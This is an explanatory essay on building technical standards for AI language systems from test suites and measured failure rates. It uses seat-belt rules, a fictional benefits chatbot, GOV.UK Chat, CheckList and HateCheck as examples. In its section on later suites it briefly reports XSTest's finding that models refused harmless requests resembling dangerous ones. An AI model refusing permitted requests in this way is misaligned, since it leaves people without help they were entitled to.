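# Using test suites and measured failure rates as the basis for technical standards for AI systems

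## What a test-based standard contains

A technical standard is a published document that sets requirements for a product or process, usually with a way to check them. James Davenport of the University of Bath, who convenes a working group that drafts European standards for artificial intelligence (AI), writes in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act* (2025) that a standard ideally pairs a simple requirement with a matching test. His example is a requirement that begins "A seat belt clip shall not open under a force of NNN Newtons", where NNN is a number for the committee to fill in. The clip must hold however the force is divided between the two straps. To test this, a laboratory applies the force to each strap, then splits it equally between both, and checks whether the clip opens.

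Language systems are programs that take in or produce human language, such as chatbots, translators, speech recognisers, and the large language models behind most current chatbots. People can judge such a system's answers and count the wrong ones, so a committee could in principle write the same sort of rule for it, requiring a chatbot to give fewer than a set number of wrong answers in a thousand. But Davenport's requirement for the clip covers every possible split of the force, while the test tries only a few. Engineers can accept this because a clip that holds at the extremes and in the middle will almost certainly hold in between. Nobody has that assurance with a chatbot, which may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when a user words it differently.

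### The parts, seen on a real buckle

Davenport's clip has a real counterpart in *Regulation No 16* (2011), the seat-belt rules of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). That version fills 94 pages, and the buckle alone shows why a simple requirement needs so much supporting detail.

The seat belt regulation first sets its scope, which covers belts for people of adult build, in forward-facing or rearward-facing seats, in listed classes of vehicle. Child seats fall under a separate regulation. It then defines failure. A buckle fails if it breaks, distorts badly or comes loose under load, or if it opens at a force below 1 decanewton (daN, about the weight of a kilogram). It also fails if the wearer would need more than 6 daN to open it after a simulated crash, because a buckle that stayed shut could pass a strength test and still trap its wearer in a burning car.

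The test method sets out the laboratory's steps in order. A machine pulls on one seat-belt buckle with a force of up to 980 daN, roughly the weight of a tonne. Other buckles go through 5,000 openings and closings, a 50-hour corrosion test with salt solution, 500 more openings and closings, and a crash on a trolley with a dummy in the belt. The laboratory then measures the force needed to open them. The instructions specify even the grain size of the quartz in a dust test, because two laboratories testing the same belt should reach the same verdict. The method still needs revision. In June 2025, the UN forum responsible for the regulation adopted a proposal to clarify how to perform the buckle-opening test, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R16* (2025).

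The pass mark is the number that separates a pass from a failure. The buckle's pass marks are 980 daN for strength and 6 daN for opening, and every sample has to meet them. A chatbot's pass mark would have to be a failure rate, because no one expects a chatbot never to err. A failure rate is the number of failures divided by a stated unit of use, such as answers or conversations, and testing it requires statistics that are mostly unnecessary for the buckle.

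A test-based standard also specifies what evidence must be kept and when a changed product must be retested. A seat-belt manufacturer who applies for approval hands over drawings, a technical description and six samples, one of them purely for reference. The testers keep a piece of the strap for as long as the approval stays valid, so someone can examine the material if a dispute comes up years later. The retesting rules set how far a product may change before the old result lapses. A different buckle, weave or even strap colour can turn a belt into a new type, but a belt that has passed the crash test for one vehicle need not repeat it for another whose anchorage points all lie within 50 mm of the tested ones. Software makers can alter a product overnight, so they will have to consider retesting far more often than belt makers do.

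ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), a guide from the two main international standards bodies for committees that write standards, separates three types of provision: requirements for the product, methods for testing it, and rules for conformity assessment, which is the demonstration that the product fulfils its requirements. It also says a standard should be neutral about who does the checking, so that the maker, a customer and an independent laboratory can all work from the same document.

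### An invented chatbot

Suppose a benefits office puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about who may claim. The office and its chatbot are fictional, and all figures about them are illustrative. A standard for the chatbot would need the same parts as the one for the seat belt buckle. Its scope might be questions about eligibility for the office's own benefits, typed in by members of the public. The evidence would include the version of the software, every test question and every answer. The office would want a new test whenever the maker changed the model. Unlike a seat belt, the chatbot would also need a new test whenever the government changed the benefit rules, because an answer that was right last month could now be wrong even if the chatbot hadn't changed.

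The standard counts all wrong answers as failures, and separately counts the serious failure of telling an eligible person not to apply. If the chatbot says a form has six pages when it has eight, the applicant loses very little, but an eligible person who is told not to apply may go without the money for months and never find out why.

The standard needs to measure both total errors and serious failures. Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they may claim, and 300 of them are eligible. A chatbot that told everyone to apply would give 700 wrong answers, none of them serious, while one that turned everyone away would give 300 wrong answers, all of them serious. If the standard counted only total errors, it would rate the second chatbot higher.

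### How a standard gets the force of law

Under the World Trade Organization's definitions, which the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2022) reprints in a handbook, compliance with a standard is voluntary and compliance with a "technical regulation" is mandatory. A government can turn a standard into a technical regulation with very little drafting, as Britain did with seat belts.

On Davenport's timeline, the British Standards Institution (BSI) began to discuss seat belts around 1955 and published its standard, BS 3254, in 1960. For some years carmakers could ignore it. The Minister of Transport, Barbara Castle, then made the *Motor Vehicles (Construction and Use) (Amendment) (No. 2) Regulations 1967*, which required cars registered from 1 April of that year to have belts for the driver and one front passenger. Each belt had to bear the number BS 3254:1960 and BSI's certification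 mark. (Davenport dates compulsory fitting to 1966, and the 1967 regulations amended a set from that year.) Castle put no strength test for belts into the regulations but relied on BSI's standard, so carmakers had to fit belts that met a standard that had been voluntary.

Drivers could still choose not to wear the belts. *Seat Belts*, a history by the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), lists a series of failed bills in the 1970s, including one that the House of Lords defeated by 55 votes to 53. Wearing a belt in the front seats became compulsory only on 31 January 1983, sixteen years after the law that required carmakers to fit them, and at first only for a three-year trial. For the back seats, carmakers had to fit belts from 1987 and adults had to wear them from 1991. A product standard covers the belt but not whether people wear it. Similarly, a standard for the benefits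 chatbot would not stop an office from sending people to it with questions outside its scope.

According to Davenport, UN Regulation 16 replaced the British standard in 2002. The law still relies on named standards. Where a car must have seat belts, they must meet British or European standards named in the law, or equivalents, and display an approval mark, according to the UK government's guidance in *Seat belts in cars and dual purpose vehicles*.

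The international standards for AI come from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, which wrote the drafting guide. The two have shared a subcommittee on AI since 2017. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, created a joint AI committee called JTC 21 in 2021. The members of these organisations are national bodies such as BSI, France's AFNOR and Germany's DIN, which are generally independent of their governments. Experts apply through these bodies to take part in drafting. JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 under development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. The 18 include several technical reports, which contain no requirements, so nobody can pass or fail them.

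European law gives some of these standards a special status. The European Commission asks the standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the published version against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard and carries a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must presume that a product which complies with it meets the matching legal requirements. An authority that believes the product breaks the law has to prove it, whereas otherwise the maker would have to prove that the product complies. Makers may still prove compliance by other means, though few will want the extra work if a harmonised standard exists. If the pass mark is set too low, authorities in every EU country would have to presume that a poor chatbot which barely passed meets those requirements.

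### Tests that rank and tests that decide

Developers already run many tests on language systems, but most are benchmarks, which rank systems against each other. If one chatbot scores 92% and another 90%, a buyer learns which did better on those questions, but not whether 92% is good enough for a chatbot that claimants will use. A conformity test has a pass mark, fixed in advance, that defines what is good enough, and each product passes or fails.

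The difference affects which questions go in the test. People who build benchmarks want hard questions that spread the systems out, so a benchmark on which every system scores 100% is no longer useful to them. A conformity test still works when everything on the market passes. Every new car has a seat-belt buckle that holds 980 daN, and no one proposes raising the load to rank the buckles. The test for the benefits chatbot needs the questions that claimants really ask, including the dull ones.

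### Results or working methods

Regulation 16 is mostly a performance standard, meaning that it requires a measured result from the product and lets the maker decide how to achieve it, though it also fixes some design details, such as a red release button. A process standard requires the maker to work in a certain way and document it. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first published standard in support of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. EN 18286 is a process standard that sets requirements for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems. However, a draft ISO standard, number 23282, covers methods for evaluating language systems.

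Measured results are attractive because outsiders can check them. A laboratory can pull on a buckle without seeing the maker's files, and if the buckle gives way at 900 daN, it fails the test, however good the paperwork. Process rules seldom reveal failures so clearly. A chatbot company could hold every review meeting, sign every form, and still sell the benefits office a product that turns eligible people away, and an auditor who looked only at the forms would find nothing to object to.

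People who favour process rules reply that tests cannot check everything a standard requires, and engineers who write tests support this view. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops the standards for web pages and browsers, told its working groups in older guidance to attach a disclaimer to their test materials saying that passing all the tests does not guarantee that a product fully conforms to the specification. The tests cover only a sample of the specification's requirements. Aviation relies on process rules for its software partly because the worst failures are too rare for any feasible test to catch. Some requirements also have no failure rate to measure. The Commission has asked for AI Act standards in ten areas, among them risk management, record keeping and human oversight. The benefits office could not find out by counting wrong answers whether the chatbot's logs are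 usable, or whether staff can step in when a conversation goes badly.

One document can combine the two approaches. Regulation 16 has both laboratory tests and a chapter on conformity of production, because a factory could submit good samples and then make something different.

Sceptics doubt the measured failure rates themselves. Davenport gives the example of a cancer that one person in a hundred has. One test always reports "no cancer", so it is wrong 1% of the time. Another flags every real case but also flags 2% of the healthy 99%, so it is wrong 1.98% of the time. The first test is useless, yet it has a lower error rate than the useful second one. The Commission seems to have anticipated this problem. In its request to the standards bodies, it defined "accuracy" as the capability of a system to perform the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing this with the narrower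 statistical measure.

The cancer example is a strong argument against relying on a single overall error rate, but a much weaker one against measurement, because a committee can count missed cancers separately, just as the benefits chatbot's standard includes a count of the eligible people it turns away. Davenport's other worry, which he calls "teaching to the test", is harder to answer. He cites the Dieselgate scandal, in which carmakers in effect programmed their cars to recognise the test track. Counting more kinds of failure would not have helped, because the cars would have behaved well on every count during the test.

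## Deciding what counts as a failure

GOV.UK Chat, a real British chatbot much like the invented one, answers questions about tax, benefits and visas. It launched in the GOV.UK app on 14 May 2026, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In two earlier pilots, more than 10,000 people asked it 26,000 questions. The agency's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest measurement to 90%.

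For that 90% figure, assessors call an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published government content. An answer that falls short often covers only part of the question, so the remaining 10% could include some answers that left out a minor detail and others that left out the one fact that mattered. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* describes a reply that omitted a threshold and did not ask for the facts needed to tell whether it applied. The chatbot also answers only 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% covers just the questions it answered, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

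Before anyone writes a test question, a committee has to decide what the system's task is, who uses it and under what conditions, how serious each kind of failure is, and what unit to count failures in. It also has to define failure clearly enough that two graders would reach the same verdict.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

If 10,000 people take each of Davenport's two cancer tests, 100 of them have the cancer. The test that always reports "no cancer" misses all 100, while the useful test finds them all but wrongly flags 198 healthy people. Overall accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, so it favors the first test, which makes 100 errors rather than 198. The useful test is better if a missed cancer is more than 1.98 times as bad as a false alarm, and few doctors would put the ratio that low.

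*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8%. It discusses two measures that separate the types of error: recall, the share of real cases that a test finds, and precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. Davenport's useful test has a recall of 100% and a precision of about 34%, while the useless one has a recall of zero.

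A committee could also give each missed case a weight and add up the weights. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that this assumes one can trade a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service. A weighted total also hides which kinds of failure occurred. Suppose the benefits standard counted one serious failure as twenty minor ones (all figures for the benefits office are illustrative). In a thousand answers, a chatbot that turned away five eligible people would score the same as one that gave a hundred wrong page counts.

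Severity classes avoid this by giving each kind of failure its own count and its own limit. Setting the limits still requires a value judgement, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, but one that people can see and argue about. Classes also fit the AI Act's definition of risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity, whereas an overall failure rate covers only the probability.

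### The task comes before the metric

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) uses the wider definition of accuracy, as the ability to do the task a system was designed for. Under the decision, the standards must require makers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics, taking account of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) had complained in early 2022 that the draft AI Act relied wrongly on accuracy metrics, and also used cancer diagnosis as its example.

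A weakness of the definition is that the maker decides what the system was designed to do. A company whose chatbot did badly on eligibility questions could say that it built the chatbot to help people find forms. So a standard that sets a pass mark should also specify the task.

Davenport concludes that standards need "tasks" as well as "metrics". An international catalogue of language tasks, ISO/IEC TR 23281, is on its way. ISO describes it as an overview that also covers competing names for the same task and the variants of each. The comment period on the committee draft has closed, and as a technical report it will contain no requirements. It sorts tasks into eight families:

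- shallow analysis of language, such as identifying which language a text is in
- identifying and profiling authors
- analysing and mining documents
- analysing and mining whole collections of texts
- semantics and meaning
- interaction with users
- generating text
- converting between modalities, such as speech and writing

Language identification shows why a task must be defined before its failures can be. The draft splits it into five variants, for plain text, speech, sign language, images of documents, and text that appears in a scene, such as a street sign. In a scene, the system must also draw a box around each piece of text, so it fails if it misses one of two signs, even if it correctly identifies the language of the other.

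Even for plain text, the maker has to supply a list of languages. If the list includes Dutch but not Flemish, "Dutch" is the right answer for a Flemish newspaper article, but if the list has separate entries for the two, the same answer is a failure. Davenport notes that the buyer therefore has to decide what counts as a language, and he also asks about American and British English. The variant also allows the answer "none of these", and he adds that AI systems are generally poor at saying they don't know. A figure such as "95% correct" has no meaning until someone settles these points.

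A benefits chatbot falls into several families at once, because it has to interpret a question, find the relevant rule, hold a conversation and write an answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes tests of individual components and of the whole system. Developers need both, but a standard can concentrate on the whole system, because a claimant who gets a wrong answer does not care whether the search or the writing caused it.

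### Who is asking, and what to count

*Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino's SNAP evals* (Willison, 2025) gives an example from Dave Guarino, who tests language models on questions about SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In Texas all applicants face limits on their assets, while in California the vast majority do not. The answer "You have too much in savings" can be right in one state and wrong in the other, so a standard has to name the place as well as the date of the rules. It also has to allow for uncertainty. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino counts it as progress that newer models answer "maybe" instead of "no", but an answer key that offered only yes and no would mark "maybe" wrong.

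Users often leave out information that a chatbot needs to give a good answer. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, published in June 2026, tested models on 459 SNAP scenarios. Policy experts validated a list of criteria for a good reply to each question, 2,931 in all. Models that had to reply at once, without searching the web, met 28.2% of the criteria on average. When they could ask follow-up questions, they met 52.7%. A standard that judged only the first reply would penalize a chatbot for asking "How old are you?", even though any good caseworker would ask that.

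That is an argument for counting conversations, and the choice of unit changes the failure rate a great deal. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and each conversation contains five answers. If the errors are independent, 9.6% of conversations contain at least one (1 − 0.98⁵). If the errors cluster, so that one misunderstanding makes every answer in a conversation wrong, the figure could be as low as 2%. The Government Digital Service scored both units in its web pilot, reviewing 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs. Failures per hour suits a system that runs continuously, such as live captioning, but in a chat it would make a slow system look better because it gives fewer answers per hour.

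Vals AI scores individual criteria rather than whole answers, and gives each criterion the same weight. As of October 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.9% of them. If a typical question has six criteria and the model meets each independently, only about 21% of its answers would meet all six. The true share is probably higher, because a model that interprets a question correctly tends to meet several of its criteria together. Even so, the 76.9% is not comparable with GOV.UK Chat's 90%, which counts an answer only if it is right in every respect.

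### Certifying the model or the application

Defining failure is manageable for a system with one job. In Frazier, Jones and Patja's podcast *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing* (2024), Jones contrasts a chest X-ray system, which testers can check against its specific purpose, with large language models, which can do thousands of things. The developers of these models do not know who will use them or how, so testers have no clear goal. A committee would need to define failure separately for nearly every task, because an invented detail is a failure in benefits advice but expected in a short story.

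Certifying the model could let a single round of tests serve thousands of buyers, many of them too small to pay for their own. It also makes sense for dangers that hardly depend on the application, such as help with building weapons.

For a benefits chatbot, though, the results do not carry over from the bare model. In Vals AI's June study, Claude Opus 4.8 met 36.6% of the criteria when it had to reply at once without searching, and 68.1% when it could search and ask questions. With these aids, MiniMax-M3 rose from seventh of the twelve models to second and Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from first to seventh, so an office that chose the best bare model would have got the seventh-best one for its chatbot.

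GOV.UK Chat has several components besides its language model. Software searches government guidance for relevant passages and sorts questions by what the user wants. The model writes its answer from those passages, and separate guardrails check both the question and the answer. A fault in the search could double the system's failure rate even if the model stayed the same.

European law also points towards testing the application. The AI Act's *Recital 74* ties the appropriate level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues observe that machine-learning research mostly compares models with each other, whereas the Act implicitly calls for judging applications. This requires more testing, since an office that swaps in a new model has a new application to test. A model maker's own results could shorten the work but not replace it, just as a seat-belt buckle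 has its own pull test but the whole belt must still be tested on a crash trolley.

### Whether a score means what its name suggests

Abdu and Jacobs (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that metrics for AI sound technical and objective but stand for "ill-specified social phenomena". One safety leaderboard lets users tick boxes for "Ethics", "Fairness", "Privacy" and "Non-toxicity", as if each were a quantity like weight. In other fields, experts and interested parties agree on a standard before evaluators test against it. In AI, developers publish evaluations first, and policymakers treat them as though they had gone through the same deliberation. Somebody has decided whose harms count, but people can't see that decision in the score.

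Researchers who study tests call the technical side of this problem construct validity, the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) started from 46,114 conference articles published between 2018 and 2024 and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Only about 41% of the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence of construct validity. Hardly any of this work was meant for certifying products, so the finding doesn't show that conformity tests are unsound, but a committee should not expect to be able to adopt an existing benchmark as it is.

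Safety benchmarks have the same problem. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews 210 of them, finds that people confuse measures such as refusal rates with real-world outcomes, although halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports that earlier studies consistently found substantial disagreement among such benchmarks.

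Even checks on validity can conflict. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined whether economic benchmarks for AI measure anything distinct from a general ability to do well on tests. A structural check, which looked at the pattern of scores across models, indicated that they do not, but a predictive check indicated that they do. For a standard, prediction matters more, because the benefits office wants to know whether a chatbot that passes will mislead fewer claimants.

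The best reply to Abdu and Jacobs is to claim less. A certificate can state how often the chatbot told eligible people not to apply, rather than call it "trustworthy". Anyone with the benefit rules can then check each case without a theory of trust. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes the intermediate step as turning a background concept into a systematised one before building the instrument. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) narrows its claim in a similar way. It examines whether one of five benchmarks measures a model's tendency to decline harmful requests, setting aside a general "safety" score averaged over all five. Research can answer this narrower question, though the answer may still be no.

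The reply seems right but incomplete for the benefits chatbot, because somebody still has to write the list of failures. The Government Digital Service's six evaluation criteria include "reputational safety", which a claimants' group might not have put on its own list. Some harms also occur when everything the chatbot says is correct. A claimant may give up on an answer that is hard to follow, or may never phone the adviser who would have spotted a second benefit. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this as a problem of content validity, meaning whether a test covers its whole subject or only the part that is easy to measure. Even if a test has such gaps, buyers may take a certificate to mean that the product is safe.

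Abdu and Jacobs do not think that making evaluations more like standards would solve the political problem. They still want proper standards to be agreed before the evaluations, and they want domain experts and the people affected to have a say in them. For the benefits office, that means putting claimants' advisers on the committee that defines failure.

### A failure definition for the benefits chatbot

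Such a committee might produce the following text. The rules and figures in it are illustrative.

1. Task: the chatbot tells members of the public whether they may claim the office's benefits.
2. Users and conditions: users type in English, about themselves or someone they are helping. They may misspell words, leave out facts or ask two things at once. If a question concerns another office's benefits, the chatbot must say that it cannot answer and tell the user whom to contact.
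3. Answer key: two benefits officers write the key from the rules in force on the test date, before they see any answers. Where the outcome depends on facts that the user has not given, the key names those facts.
4. Failure: an answer fails if it contradicts the key or omits a condition that would change what the user should do. It also fails if it breaks the rule in clause 2 about other offices' benefits. Tone and length do not count.
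5. Severity: a failure is serious if an eligible user who believed the answer would not apply, or would apply too late. It is moderate if the user would lose time or money in some other way, for instance by making a hopeless claim. It is minor if the user would lose very little.
6. Non-answers: a reply to an in-scope question that neither applies the rules nor asks for a missing fact is a non-answer. Non-answers have a separate limit.
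7. Units: the laboratory reports all failures per 1,000 answers, and serious failures per 1,000 conversations. A conversation counts as a serious failure if it ends before the chatbot has corrected a serious error.
8. Graders: two graders judge every answer separately, and a third settles disagreements. If the two disagree on more than a tenth of the answers that either of them failed, the committee must clarify the wording and have the answers graded again.

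Clause 8 excludes the answers that both graders passed because failures are rare, and two graders who each failed 2% of answers at random would still agree on about 96% of them. Even experts can disagree. When Bean and colleagues had 46 articles reviewed twice, the reviewers' agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On questions with two options, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. Agreement is also not enough to make a test good. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a test can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it should cover.

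For example, a woman of seventy with £9,000 in savings might ask whether she can claim, without giving her age. The office's rules exclude people with more than £8,000 but exempt everyone over 66. If the chatbot answers "No, the savings limit is £8,000", it quotes a real rule, but this is a serious failure because she qualifies and would not apply. If it asks her age and then tells her she qualifies, it passes. If it replies that anyone may apply and the office will decide, the reply isn't false, but the graders record a non-answer. Without clause 6, a maker could meet every limit with a chatbot that gave everyone this reply.

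## Building the test suite

People wrote test questions for language software long before chatbots. From December 1993 to March 1996, the European Commission funded a project called TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing), which covered English, French and German. *TSNLP*, by Lehmann, Oepen and colleagues, describes about 5,000 items per language, mostly short sentences or phrases that isolate one point of grammar. Nearly two-thirds are deliberately ungrammatical. The team made these from correct ones by replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words, so that "He saw the boy" became "He the boy saw". If a grammar checker accepted the second version, its developer could trace the fault to how it handled word order, because nothing else had changed.

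Aerospatiale, the project's industrial partner, ran the French items through a commercial grammar checker, which could not fully analyse 19% of them and often accepted incorrect sentences. The 19% figure does not show how often the checker would fail on ordinary writing, such as a letter, because the team had not worked out how common each construction is in real text. They left that for future work, and many later suites also lack this information.

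### The CheckList grid

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, set out the method that many later suites borrow from, and called it CheckList. The tester draws a grid. Each row is an ability that the system needs, such as vocabulary, negation, understanding names, following the order of events or coping with typos. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple cases with known answers. A program that judges the mood of customer comments should not call "The food is not poor" negative.
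- An invariance test changes something that should make no difference, such as the city in a tweet to an airline. The program fails if its verdict changes.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. If the tester adds "You are lame." to a tweet, the program must not rate the tweet as more positive.

Invariance and directional tests can work without an answer key, because the tester only compares two outputs from the same system. This makes them easy to run on thousands of real messages that nobody has labelled.

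The benefits chatbot could have all three kinds of test (its rules and figures here are illustrative). A man of forty with £2,000 in savings asks whether he can claim, and the answer should be yes. Changing his name from Simon to Samir should not change the answer. If his savings rise from £7,000 to £9,000, past the £8,000 limit, the answer should change to no. For a woman of seventy, who is exempt from the limit, the same rise should not affect the answer. So the people who write the tests need to know the benefit rules at least as well as they know the software.

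CheckList turns a few ideas into thousands of test cases by using templates, which are sentences with blanks. In the template "I {NEGATION} {POS_VERB} the {THING}", a computer fills the blanks with every combination of words from three lists, so three lists of ten entries would produce 1,000 sentences. A language model can suggest words for the lists, and the tester sorts them. The benefits office could write "I am [age] and have [amount] in savings. Can I claim?" and let a program work out the right answers from the rules. Twenty ages and fifty amounts would produce 1,000 questions, but because they would all have the same wording, they would be poor evidence of how well the system answers claimants who phrase the question differently.

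The tester then works out a failure rate for each cell of the grid. For Google's program, the rates for vocabulary were 15.0% on minimum functionality, 16.2% on invariance and 34.6% on directional expectation. Some cells stay empty because no sensible test fits them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial programs in November 2019, and a few of the results were startling:

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
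|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences with plainly positive or negative adjectives | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Location changed | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
| "The food is not poor" and similar | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" and similar | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

These programs are now outdated, but the table still shows why a grid is useful. BERT, a research model in the same study, was right on 91.5% of the sentences containing negation in a standard benchmark, yet it failed 84.8% of the cases in the bottom row. The benchmark average had hidden a serious weakness. The 100% figures are failure rates for only one sentence pattern, and a company whose customers never write that way would never see the problem.

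Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps people find bugs. The Microsoft team behind the program in the table already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, but in about five hours it came up with roughly 30 tests and found many bugs it had not known about. In a second study, 18 people with some training in language software had two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those who worked unaided found an average of 2.2 bugs that they rated as at least worth fixing. Those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given templates found 6.2.

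The templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but the number of bugs found rose only from 5.5 to 6.2. With six people in each group, that difference could easily be chance. Most of the benefit seems to come from a list that reminds people what to test, and that list can fit on one page of a standard.

### Choosing the rows and checking the cases

*CheckList* drew up its own general list of abilities and told users to add others. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a suite for programs that detect hate speech, also drew on interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate, most of whom had been targets of it themselves. The interviews and a review of earlier research produced 59 candidate functions. For example, several interviewees complained that moderation systems catch people who quote abuse to condemn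 it, so the suite tests for this error.

The final version has 29 functions. Eighteen cover hateful posts, and eleven cover harmless posts that look like them, such as "I love immigrants" next to "I hate immigrants". The harmless posts catch programs that merely react to certain words. Without them, a program that flagged everything would score 100%. Perspective, a commercial program from Google's Jigsaw, classified 89.5% of the hateful cases correctly in December 2020 but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. On sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die", it was right 3.8% of the time.

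Röttger and colleagues had five trained annotators label each of their 3,901 draft cases. On 99.4% of them, at least four of the five agreed with the intended label. The team removed the other 22 cases. They also removed everything from the same templates, so that no target group would have fewer cases than the rest, which left 3,728 cases.

Agreement was this high partly because the team dropped functions on which interviewees and researchers disagreed, including hateful humour. This is reasonable for a research tool, but it could make a standard much less useful. If the benefits committee removed every question on which its two officers disagreed, it would have a clean answer key but would probably lose the questions the chatbot was most likely to get wrong. It would do better to keep those questions and accept more than one answer to them, or at least to publish how many it dropped.

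A good result on a suite like this also means less than a bad one. Failing the test for quoted abuse reveals a weakness in a program, but passing shows only that the program lacks that particular weakness. Röttger and colleagues call this "negative predictive power" and warn developers not to claim more from a good result.

### What later suites changed

Researchers have since adapted CheckList for translation, clinical text and a set of 12 languages, according to *AutoTestForge* (2025). The paper also notes that good CheckList templates are hard to design, and that a grid with one ability per row can miss how abilities interact. For example, a chatbot might handle typos and negation separately but fail when the word "not" is misspelled.

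Some newer tools have language models write the test cases. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) even has a model propose the abilities to test. It instructs the model to offer creative ideas that separate stronger models from weaker ones, which suits a benchmark better than a conformity test.

*XSTest* (2023) also uses harmless look-alikes, testing whether large language models refuse safe requests that resemble dangerous ones. It found that several leading models of the time overreacted to particular words. One model declined to explain "how to blow up a balloon" and called the question meaningless. A claimant who asked "Can I kill my old claim and start again?" might have the same problem.

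Suites for agents, systems that take actions as well as talk, have moved further from CheckList. In Yao, Shinn and colleagues' *τ-bench* (2024), a language model plays the customer of an airline or a shop. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes how each task gives the customer an identity, a history and a goal, such as moving to an earlier flight, and gives the agent rules to follow. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state. This avoids arguments over wording, but it only works where a conversation changes a database. The benefits chatbot only gives advice, so someone still has to read its answers.

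τ-bench also runs each task several times, because a language system can answer the same question differently on different days. The best agents of 2024 completed fewer than half of the tasks, and in the shop they succeeded eight times out of eight on fewer than a quarter. Agents have improved enormously since, but repetition is still worthwhile. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) collected 9,000 answers per model to just 90 prompts, and reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ substantially in how often they fail.

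### Stress tests and samples of real use

CheckList and HateCheck are both designed to find weaknesses, and their mix of cases reflects that. About 69% of HateCheck's cases are hateful, compared with 5% to 6% of the tweets in the two collections that the HateCheck team used to train its own models. *Evaluating testing methods by delivered reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) calls this debug testing, in which testers look for defects so that someone can repair them. Operational testing instead draws cases at random from expected use to estimate how reliable the software is. The paper describes special cases in which debug testing leads to the better program after developers fix every failure found, and others in which operational testing does. But debug testing gives no defensible estimate of the repaired program's reliability.

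An old study of IBM software shows that the number of faults in a program can be a poor guide to how often it fails. About a third of the faults it examined were so obscure that each would cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao (2026) calculates in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that removing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2, ten times as many.

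To estimate a failure rate in use, then, the tester needs to know what people use the system for and how often. This is the operational profile, which Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, developed at AT&T Bell Labs as a guide to both development and testing. In its simplest form it is a list of everything users do with a system, with a probability for each item. For the benefits chatbot it might have three lines (all figures are illustrative):

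| Type of question | Share of use | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About one rule, such as the savings limit | 80% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| About several rules at once | 15% | 2% | 0.3% |
| About a recent change in circumstances | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| All questions | 100% | | 1.2% |

The chatbot fails on 1.2% of the questions it receives. If the laboratory had written a suite with equal numbers of each type of question, the measured failure rate would have been the plain average of 0.5%, 2% and 10%, which is about 4.2%, or three and a half times the real rate. With a pass mark of 2%, the chatbot would have failed because of the mix of questions in the suite.

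The equal suite is still useful if the laboratory weights each type's failure rate by its share of real use. With 1,000 questions of each type, the laboratory would see about 5, 20 and 100 failures, and the weighted total would again be 1.2%. A random sample of 3,000 real questions would give the same total but would include only about 150 questions on changed circumstances, with 15 failures among them, so the maker would learn much less about the chatbot's worst subject. Zhao points out that weighting cannot make up for questions that the suite omits. If 2% of real questions were of a fourth type, and the chatbot got half of those wrong, its true failure rate would be nearly 2.2%.

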